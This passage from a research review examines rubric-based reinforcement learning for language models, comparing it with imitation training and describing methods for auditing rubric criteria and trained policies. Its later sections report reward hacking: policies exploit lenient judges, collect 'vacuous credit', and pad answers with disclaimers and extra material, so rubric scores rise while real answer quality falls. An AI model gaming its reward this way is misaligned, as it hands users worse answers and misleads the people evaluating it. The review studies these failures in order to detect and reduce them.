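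All three mechanisms use knowledge that the experts already have, at least in pieces. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". Rubric training can still lead to answers unlike any the experts wrote, because it rewards the policy's own attempts, but only if the base model is capable of producing those answers.

### Expert answers and rubrics from the same benchmark

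HealthBench allows a fairly direct comparison because it has physician-written criteria for every prompt and reference answers for most of them. Gunjal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on part of the benchmark and tested it on other prompts. The model scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on the expert answers and 34.8% after reinforcement learning with the human-written rubrics, in which a judge gave each response a single overall rating. In a separate experiment in the paper, the untrained model scored 8.2% on a 1,000-prompt HealthBench subset, so imitating the experts probably helped, but much less than rubric training.

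Two other runs suggest that rubrics account for only a small part of the 14.4-point gap between cloning and rubric training. In one, the judge rated the policy's answers against the expert answer instead of a rubric, and the policy scored 31.7%. So 11.3 of the 14.4 points came from rewarding the policy's own answers instead of making it copy the experts', and the rubrics added the other 3.1. In the other run, the judge had neither a rubric nor an expert answer, and the policy still scored 23.9%, more than the clone. The judge's own medical knowledge affects all these reinforcement-learning runs but not cloning.

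In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) separate the expert material from the training method more fully. Besides ordinary fine-tuning and rubric rewards, they use a method called guided training here. The policy writes an answer, and a copy of the model with either the rubric or the reference answer in its prompt rates each token. The policy learns to match those ratings without seeing the rubric or reference answer. The table gives HealthBench scores in percent, with the best of four variants for each kind of guided training.

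| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 26.9 | 14.1 |
| Copying reference answers | 13.6 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Copying answers the base model wrote with the rubric in view | 16.9 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Guided by the reference answer | 17.2 | 27.4 | 13.4 |
| Guided by the rubric | 21.5 | 34.7 | 21.3 |
| Rubric score as reward | 19.3 | 26.8 | 11.6 |

On the two Qwen models, copying never helped, whatever the source of the copied text. Guided training with the rubric helped all three models and beat guided training with the reference answer by 4 to 8 points. Because the method is the same and only the material changes, this is better evidence than most that a model learns something from criteria that it doesn't learn from a single good answer. Rubric rewards (last row), the kind of training this section is about, did less well. They gave a small gain on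 one Qwen model, no gain on the other and a loss on Llama, where copying the reference answers did much better. Bablani and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate.

To find out why a reference answer teaches less, the researchers also measured how much probability the guiding model assigned to the reference answer compared with other answers that satisfied the rubric. The reference was about 3.3 times as probable per token as the others when the model had the reference in its prompt, but about half as probable when it had the rubric. This fits the necessary-condition reading, since the rubric does not seem to pull the model toward one particular answer. But any model assigns high probability to a text already in its prompt, and the researchers had selected the other answers, which GPT-4.1 generated, for satisfying the rubric.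 Without the same measurement for a model with neither in its prompt, it is hard to tell how much the rubric itself changed these probabilities.

The result was more extreme with a larger model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's reference answers lowered its score on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest prompts from 19.9% to 0.04%. Rubric training on the easier prompts raised the score from 14.7% to 44.6%. The starting scores differ because the two tests used different judges and the imitation-trained model answered without reasoning first, which put it at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning probably damaged abilities the model already had, since 0.04% is implausibly low as a measure of the physicians' knowledge. Rubric training also made the model's answers longer, less concise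 and less readable.

Imitation sometimes scores higher than rubric training. In *OPD Before RL*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on science questions after training to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric, compared with 65.1% after direct rubric training. In another comparison, discussed later, fine-tuning on a dataset's released answers beat rubric training on HealthBench by 35.1 to 31.9, but it lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

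Combining the two methods may work better than using either alone. The science model that trained first by imitation and then on rubric rewards reached 81.5%. Imitation can enable a model to give answers it would never have given before, and rubric rewards can then make the good ones more common.

### The AI co-scientist study

None of the HealthBench comparisons above includes a score for the expert answers, so they cannot show how far a model trained to imitate those answers scored below them. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does report such a score. The trained model receives a research goal and writes a plan for reaching it. To build the training data, Llama-4-Maverick extracted a goal, a list of criteria and a reference plan from each of a set of published papers, and Claude-4-Sonnet cut each list to ten criteria.

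During training, the judge was a frozen model from the same Qwen family as the policy. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. Claude-4-Sonnet then scored the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B.

| Plans | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Reference plans | 24.1% |
| Base model | 12.0% |
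| Fine-tuned on the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Rubric-trained, with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Rubric-trained, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Trained on the general guidelines alone | 20.9% |

A model that perfectly imitated the reference plans would have met 24.1% of the criteria, as the plans themselves do. The model actually trained to imitate them met 3.4%, fewer than the base model. It copied the style of the plans, down to the first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The rubric-trained model met 29.7%. Of its 26.3-point lead over the imitation-trained model, 20.7 points reflect the imitation-trained model falling short of the reference plans, and only 5.6 reflect the rubric-trained model surpassing them.

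Those 5.6 points are also weak evidence that the policy surpassed any experts. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the reference plans with both the paper and the criteria in front of it, but Goel and colleagues say that it left out many important details and produced vague summaries. The human experts here are the papers' authors, and the criteria describe what they did. A full account of their real plan should therefore meet most of the criteria, while the best policy met fewer than a third. The policy also had the advantage of training on the same kind of criteria as those in the test. With a KL penalty, it still didn't outscore the reference plans.

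The study's human evaluation avoids some of these problems. It used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the model's plans for 100 research goals with those of its base model. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

The experts preferred the rubric-trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose its plan 31 times and the other plan twice. Its average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts preferred its plans most often for addressing the stated requirements (77.1%), followed by likely research outcomes (73.4%) and soundness (72.5%). They preferred its plans less than half the time for clarity of execution (43.7%) and for feasibility (36.4%), which the study defined as having fewer unnecessary steps.

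This is good evidence that rubric training improved the plans in ways that experts value. Training limited plans to 750 words, so the experts were probably not just rewarding length. They also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, which supports treating the criteria as necessary conditions in this dataset. But they compared the trained model's plans only with the base model's, and nobody compared them with the paper authors' own, so the trained model could still be far below the people whose work supplied the rubrics.

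As training went on, Claude-4-Sonnet rated the policy's plans as less economical, while the policy's own Qwen judge rated them as more so. The policy seems to have learned to add components that satisfied criteria but made the plans less economical. The paper suggests that researchers can filter out the unnecessary steps.

Goel and colleagues say their training may be "eliciting" planning abilities the model already had, and that teaching new ones may need better algorithms. Their results partly support this. Training on the general guidelines alone, which contain nothing from the papers, raised the score from 12.0% to 20.9%, about half of the full gain. A model trained on medical rubrics also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, which suggests that general habits such as thoroughness played a role. But the paper-specific criteria account for the other half, and the model may have learned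 something from them about how good research works.

If the remark is right, the limit is set by the base model's knowledge rather than the rubric authors'. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, that limit is probably lower, because the model probably knows less about research planning than the people who wrote the papers. A model whose latent knowledge exceeds the authors' in some area could surpass them there.

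### Supervisors who do not know the answer

If training mainly brings out knowledge a model already has, a supervisor might be useful without knowing the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a weak model that only criticizes. A strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

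On competition mathematics, the critic alone solved 40% of the problems and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the critic's comments, the strong model solved 75%, which is only two more problems out of 60, so it proves little. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, the strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

It isn't clear how much of that second gain came from the comments. The researchers also reused the worst comments they could find, which had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. On IFEval, with 16 tries per prompt, the strong model succeeded on 77.8% of prompts without comments, 90.8% with comments on its own answers and 88.0% with the worst comments. Most of the benefit there may therefore come from a second attempt. On GPQA, the worst comments removed all of the benefit, which suggests that what the comments said mattered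 more.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had received the comments. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to 42.7% on GPQA. These figures come from the best checkpoints. By the end of training, the gain on GPQA had shrunk to about one point.

The training kept a critic's comment only if the revised answer passed a correctness check, which for GPQA requires an answer key. The study therefore shows that the critic doesn't need to know the answer, but it doesn't show that training can work without someone who does.

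A criterion can serve the same purpose as the critic. For example, the acidosis rubric could have included "Checks whether the stated base deficit agrees with the pH and bicarbonate" even if its author hadn't done the calculation. A policy that can apply the blood-gas formulas would then earn credit for finding an error that the author had missed. However, rubric training has no equivalent of the correctness check that removes misleading comments from the critic's training set, so a misleading criterion stays in the reward for the whole run.

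### Where the analogy with cloning holds

Rubric training is close to cloning when the criteria are taken from a reference answer and specify most of it. In the extreme case where only the reference answer can earn full marks, the ideal policy gives that answer every time as the KL penalty goes to zero, as a perfect clone of the answer's author would. The acidosis rubric partly resembles this case because it fixes the formula, the product and the dose. Each additional conventional criterion makes the two methods more similar.

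Imitation and rubric training also both reproduce mistakes that the experts share. A model trained to imitate expert answers would repeat the faulty 780 mEq, just as the rubric-trained model does. Adding more experts with the same misconception doesn't help, because their votes would only confirm it.

The analogy between rubric training and imitation fails for what the rubric does not score, because a model trained on the rubric can keep abilities that a model trained to imitate experts would lose. The proof that ties an imitator's performance to that of its experts therefore does not apply to rubric training. The analogy also fails for experts' occasional lapses, which a written criterion can correct.

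Models trained to imitate answers often do much worse than the answers they copy. Models that learn from their own attempts often avoid that loss, even when the reward comes from a reference answer rather than a rubric. This explains much of the advantage of rubric training over imitation, so the higher scores don't show that a rubric-trained model is better than any expert. None of these studies had independent judges compare a rubric-trained model's answers with the rubric authors' own.

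## Checking whether each criterion is necessary or only conventional

Most rubrics probably mix necessary and conventional criteria, so anyone judging a rubric has to check each criterion separately. The easiest check is to look for a correct answer that would fail the criterion. Stronger checks involve editing real answers or comparing several models' attempts at the task.

### Looking for a correct answer that fails

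*Rubricon* includes an "inverse test" in its instructions to the model that adds criteria to a rubric. The model checks whether a response could answer the central question correctly by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, the criterion is "path-dependent rather than answer-dependent", and the model should drop it or lower its weight. The acidosis criterion that requires 780 mEq is path-dependent, because a physician who corrects the base deficit gets a different product and a better answer. Dropping such a criterion is safer than lowering its weight, since even a small difference in score can greatly change the odds when the KL penalty is weak.

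The same instructions include a "negative test", which checks whether a response could meet the criterion and still get the central question wrong. This tests whether the criterion is sufficient, so only the inverse test, which tests whether it is necessary, helps separate necessary criteria from conventional ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks, but a tour with rest breaks can still be bad, so the negative test would cut that criterion to the lowest weight. Criteria that pass both tests come close to an answer key.

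Under another rule, a criterion may require specific figures, names or citations only if they appear in the prompt, follow from it by ordinary reasoning or are common knowledge. Otherwise the criterion rewards invented details and penalizes answers that point out the missing information. *Rubricon* suggests dropping such a criterion or rewriting it as an either-or condition that the correct behavior can meet.

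Nobody has measured how well the inverse test works alone. In *Rubricon*'s first round of refinement, only about 6 of every 31 criteria come from the steps that use the test. Those steps raise the average correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.36 to 0.40, but a rubric that copied the experts' conventions would also score well on that measure.

It helps to know what conventional criteria usually look like. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe nine defects, which they developed from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. Two of them, "rigid" and "misaligned", cover most conventional criteria. The signs are:

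- The criterion requires one tool, method, structure or format when others would do. A rubric for reading a data file in Python shouldn't insist on a particular library.
- It assumes context that the prompt doesn't give, such as a country's laws, an audience or the tools available.
- It takes points away for reasonable caveats or safety advice.
- It asks for something the user didn't request, such as academic citations in a haiku.

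Strictness is fine when it comes from the prompt. If the user wants a file with exact field names, a criterion can require them.

Models are not yet good at spotting these defects by reading. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time. It caught every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned actually were. It recognized 18% of the undamaged rubrics as having no defect.

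A simple statistical classifier did better, at 75.0%, using measures such as how many members of a simulated expert panel called each criterion essential. However, it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which nobody has for a real rubric. It also tended to confuse rigid criteria with misaligned ones, though both kinds need rewriting.

### Editing good answers to meet or fail the criterion

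The inverse test depends on the tester's imagination. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses actual answers instead. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion and the rest of the rubric, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only that criterion. The model then compares the two versions, seeing the task but not the rubric. If it prefers the original, the criterion seems to matter.

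This comparison is biased toward conventional criteria, because the edit often just removes something and leaves a worse answer. So the model also writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons.

In their example, the user asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. One answer factors the three composite numbers and then shows that 29 is prime. Editing it to fail the criterion leaves only the letter of the correct option, so the original answer is better. But a good answer can also fail the criterion by pointing out, in a single step, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that step in two doesn't improve the answer, so the second comparison is a tie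 and the criterion is dropped.

The researchers tested whether comparing answers finds bad criteria better than reading the rubrics does. They had Gemini-3.1-Pro add one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric from the original and altered versions, using either the rubric texts or answers written to satisfy them.

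| Comparing model | Material compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubric texts | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubric texts | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models that read the texts usually did worse than chance, perhaps because an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough. The research-plan experts who rated 84% of criteria as at least necessary also judged by reading, which is a reason for some caution about their ratings, although human experts may be much better at this than models. The planted criteria were also harmful, and a merely conventional criterion is probably harder to catch because it does no damage to ordinary answers.

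The comparison that starts from a failing answer seems to improve the rubrics. Rubrics built without it picked the better answer 76.1% of the time across nine sets of answer pairs, while rubrics built with both comparisons did so 79.2% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also work out what adding a criterion does to an idealized policy, one that always meets the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model. Of the base model's answers that meet the rest of the rubric, let $p$ be the share that also meet the new criterion. Let $q_{\text{met}}$ and $q_{\text{failed}}$ be the average quality of those that meet it and those that fail it. Adding the criterion changes the policy's average quality by

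$$(1-p)\,(q_{\text{met}}-q_{\text{failed}})$$

We can apply this to the earlier example with four kinds of answer by supposing that the rubric has a single criterion, which B and C meet and A and D fail. Then $p$ is 0.30, $q_{\text{met}}$ is 0.73 and $q_{\text{failed}}$ is 0.47. The criterion raises average quality by 0.18, from 0.55 to 0.73, even though it eliminates D, one of the two best kinds.

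So a criterion can be conventional and still be much better than having no criterion. Deleting it would bring back all the incomplete answers. Rewriting it so that D passes and A still fails would raise average quality to about 0.78. Average quality can't reveal that a criterion is conventional, so a tester has to look at the best answers that fail it, as the second comparison does.

That comparison works only if the model can write a good answer that fails the criterion. If it can't think of another approach, its failing answer will be poor, the edit will improve it, and a conventional criterion will look necessary. Yang and colleagues add that the comparing model may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. It would be safer to collect failing answers from several models and, where possible, from experts who disagree with the rubric authors.

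### Comparing the attempts of different solvers

A rubric's faults may also show up when several models attempt the task independently. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have a judge mark every attempt against every criterion and cite its evidence. They call a criterion unfair if attempts that do what the user wanted still fail it. Their system looks for criteria that many attempts fail, then re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the criterion is at fault. After rewriting a criterion, it can regrade the same attempts, so any change in score comes from the rewrite.

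They tested this on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using two methods of repairing rubrics. One used a single model's attempt at each task, and the other used attempts by three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. The single-model method changed 30 rubrics and the three-model method changed 29, but both methods changed only 9 of the same rubrics. For the other 20 that the three-model method changed, the single attempt showed no sign of a problem.

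Reviewer agents audited 19 of those 20 repairs. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. On 11 of the 19 tasks, they found that the benchmark's own reference workbook was wrong. So when different models agree with each other but not with a rubric, the reference is worth rechecking.

The models can also be wrong, and some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics also passed 61% of the 19 GPT-6 Astra workbooks that differed substantially from the reference, up from 11%. Part of that increase is legitimate, because some references were wrong, but part comes from the harmful repairs. The audit relied on AI reviewers and on the same attempts that had prompted the repairs, so it shows that the method can find real faults but not how often it would find them on new tasks.

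One spreadsheet case illustrates a good either-or criterion. The user wanted errors fixed in a model of a company buyout, including typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. The reference workbook had 0.053 typed into one cell. A solver replaced it with a link to another sheet, where 0.018 and 0.035 add up to the same figure. The benchmark's automatic checker counted the link as an error, although it was the kind of fix the user had requested. The *RubricCraft* criterion accepted equivalent live links, and the solver's workbook received full marks.

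### Writing separate paths for alternative solutions

Law examiners have long had to grade correct answers that differ from the model solution. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) explains that German examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and its arguments are consistent and weighty. They can still give an alternative solution fewer points if it is weakly argued.

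The simplest way to follow this rule is to give credit for the argument whatever its conclusion, but that isn't enough when the conclusion changes which steps come next. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and decides whether the candidate needs to discuss step B, which is worth six. A candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches B. Scoring that answer out of ten caps it at 40%, but scoring it out of four gives full marks for much less work. The examiner has to write a separate path for that answer, with its own steps and a comparable number of points, and personally read any answer that takes a route nobody foresaw.

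Rubric training can also use separate paths, by grouping the criteria for each one. Nagl warns that the judge must not score a contradictory answer on whichever path gives the most points. This could become a serious problem in training, because the policy would score higher by arguing both ways.

Nagl also recommends testing the judge before use by giving it a defensible alternative solution, which should not lose credit. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers this way, so it is unclear whether judges would apply separate paths correctly.

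### Six criteria for one prompt

An invented example shows how the checks work together. The owner of an online shop writes: "We launched a new checkout page on 1 March. We had 2,800 orders in February and 3,136 in March. Did the page cause the rise, and how can we find out?" An expert writes six criteria worth 20 points in total.

| | Criterion | Weight | Type | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says that comparing the two months cannot show that the page caused the rise | 5 | Necessary | None |
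| 2 | Recommends an A/B test that shows each visitor one of the two pages at random | 5 | Conventional: one method | Recommends letting chance decide either which visitors or which days get each page |
| 3 | Says to run the test for two weeks | 3 | Conventional: false precision | Bases the length of the test on the orders needed to detect a worthwhile gain |
| 4 | Names another possible cause of the rise | 3 | Necessary, but a close call | None |
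| 5 | Recommends comparing conversion rates in Google Analytics | 2 | Conventional: assumes a tool | Recommends a measure that extra traffic alone cannot raise, such as orders per visitor |
| 6 | States that orders rose by 12% | 2 | Apparently necessary | None yet |

Criterion 2 fails good answers for shops whose software can only show everyone the same page at a time, because such a shop can still run a fair test by switching pages on random days. The two-week limit in criterion 3 is a convention and also bad advice. At about 100 orders a day, each page would get around 700 orders in two weeks, and chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 5%.

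Criterion 4 is harder to classify. The inverse test counts against it, because an answer could recommend the right test without naming another cause. But adding a plausible cause would help the owner see why the monthly comparison is weak, so the edited answer would probably win. Keeping the criterion seems reasonable.

Of the two answers compared here, the conventional one states that orders rose 12%, but that this doesn't prove the page caused the rise, because a spring promotion could also have caused it. It recommends a two-week A/B test and a comparison of conversion rates in Google Analytics.

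According to the unconventional answer, February had 28 days and March had 31, so orders rose only from 100 a day to about 101, and the owner can't tell from the monthly totals whether the page helped. Its advice to the owner is to toss a coin each morning to choose that day's page, work out how many orders are needed to detect a worthwhile gain, and compare orders per visitor once the shop has that many.

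| Rubric | Conventional answer | Unconventional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20/20 = 1.00 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Criteria 2, 3 and 5 rewritten | 17/20 = 0.85 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Criterion 6 replaced as well | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Under the original rubric, the unconventional answer gets credit only for criteria 1 and 4. With a KL coefficient of 0.25, the ideal policy would multiply the odds against that answer by 11. Rewriting the three plainly conventional criteria puts the unconventional answer slightly ahead, mainly because it no longer loses points for its method.

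The unconventional answer still loses two points on criterion 6 because it never mentions 12%. The 12% figure is correct but misleading, since the three extra days account for most of the rise. An either-or condition would be too lenient, because an answer that missed the effect of the extra days would still get full credit. The last row replaces the criterion with "Accounts for the three extra days in March". The ideal policy would then multiply the odds in favor of the unconventional answer by about 2.7.

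### Mistakes that the sorter shares

Only someone who had thought about the length of the months would have replaced criterion 6. Anyone else would divide 3,136 by 2,800, get 1.12 and conclude that every correct answer must report a 12% increase. The editing test wouldn't help if the editing model had also missed the extra days, because adding a correct percentage makes an answer look more precise. Comparing solvers wouldn't help either if they all reported 12%. A sorter who shares the rubric authors' mistake will classify it as a necessary condition.

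Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this if they think alike. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed on a point the grading rules left open. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible. Aich and colleagues' simulated panel may have the same weakness, since one model writes all five expert profiles.

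It helps more to check criteria against something other than opinion, such as a calendar or, for the acidosis rubric, the blood-gas formulas. Sorters trained in a different field or tradition may also question what the rubric authors take for granted. If the policy might know more than the authors, it should be one of the solvers. *RubricCraft* focuses mostly on criteria that many attempts fail, but a policy that has noticed something everyone else missed may be the only one to fail a criterion. In those cases, someone should check the facts before treating the failure as the policy's mistake.

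## Checking a trained policy for signs of being pulled toward the rubric

A rising rubric score can't show whether a finished run went well, because the score also rises when the policy exploits the scoring. The checks below start with judge errors, so that these aren't blamed on the rubric. They then cover comparisons with and without the rubric, scores on criteria held out from training, and the length, claims and variety of the answers.

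### Ruling out judge error

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes four main training runs used to measure how much a lenient judge matters. Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical or science rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

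Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark the answer as failing it. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge, so the rise isn't limited to the smallest model.

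The rate could also rise because, once a policy has learned most of what it can, few new credits are genuine and the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. That would be less worrying, but other measures also got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% and then slipped to 36%, while the training judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, the same policy peaked at 29.3% and fell to 27.7%, while the policy trained with the strong judge stayed near 32%. Both remained above the base model's 21.4%.

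The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer hadn't stated. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, for example by crediting an answer that covered the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either judge.

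*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a simple deletion test that anyone could run before training. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements instead, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of such cases, respectively. Fan and Yoon call credit for missing content "vacuous credit". In one example, a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, and the judge marks it as met because the answer mentions that guidelines differ by region.

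Regrading answers throughout training also helps, because the final score alone can't show whether performance peaked earlier. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps for Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the largest medical run, the training judge's score on a separate benchmark climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other kept rising. But a bias against long answers could, if the policy's answers grew longer during training, so the researchers also checked which criteria the training judge overcredited.

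Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. These figures come from one run per setting.

Another check doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the tester measures how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this difference the self-internalization gap. In the four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so testers could use it to decide when to stop training. But they can't use it to detect a bad criterion, because the gap also shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy bad criteria.

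No panel is a perfect reference. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, an agreement measure on which 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, while the panel members and GPT-OSS-120B all scored 79 to 81. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be the one that is wrong.

### Comparing judgments with and without the rubric

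If a reliable judge applies the criteria correctly and the answers still get worse, the problem is probably in the criteria or in how the reward combines them. One way to find out is to have the judge compare the trained policy's answers with the base model's twice, once with the rubric in its prompt and once without.

The three-model panel did this for the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, for prompts like those used in training and for HealthBench prompts.

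| Quality | Base | Trained | Base, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The overall drop was much smaller on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the base model in about 57% of comparisons, excluding ties. A better judge helped but didn't solve the problem. In science, the policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its base model, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

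A likely cause is that most of the rubric weight rewards adding things to an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. On HealthBench, presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. The researchers present this as a correlation. They didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, and they ran each setting only once.

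The prompt also gave the judges a criterion, telling them that a response listing many items but getting several wrong should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it favors the base model's style. A tester could repeat the comparison with a neutral instruction to see how much of the preference remains.

Different judges can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B separately for four fields, with three runs in each. Two judges compared the trained policies' answers with the base model's without seeing the rubrics. The table shows how often each judge preferred the base model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

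| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments seem to have favored the extra material despite the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna's did not. Model judgments don't show how much detail readers want, so the people who will use the answers should compare at least a sample. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts did prefer the rubric-trained model's research plans, perhaps partly because training had limited the plans to 750 words.

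### Scoring on criteria held out from training

Held-out criteria give a more specific test than an overall preference. The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use two sets of HealthBench criteria, neither of which was used in training. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set that physicians agreed on, which covers whether the answer handles the main decision well for the user.

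Rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion is that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table gives averages over three runs for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

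| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
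| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

**Length** doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Cutting answers by 42% restored only about one point of appropriateness, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so length could still be causing much of the damage. The last rows are better evidence, because those policies wrote nearly as much as the one trained on the sum but scored 8 to 11 points higher.

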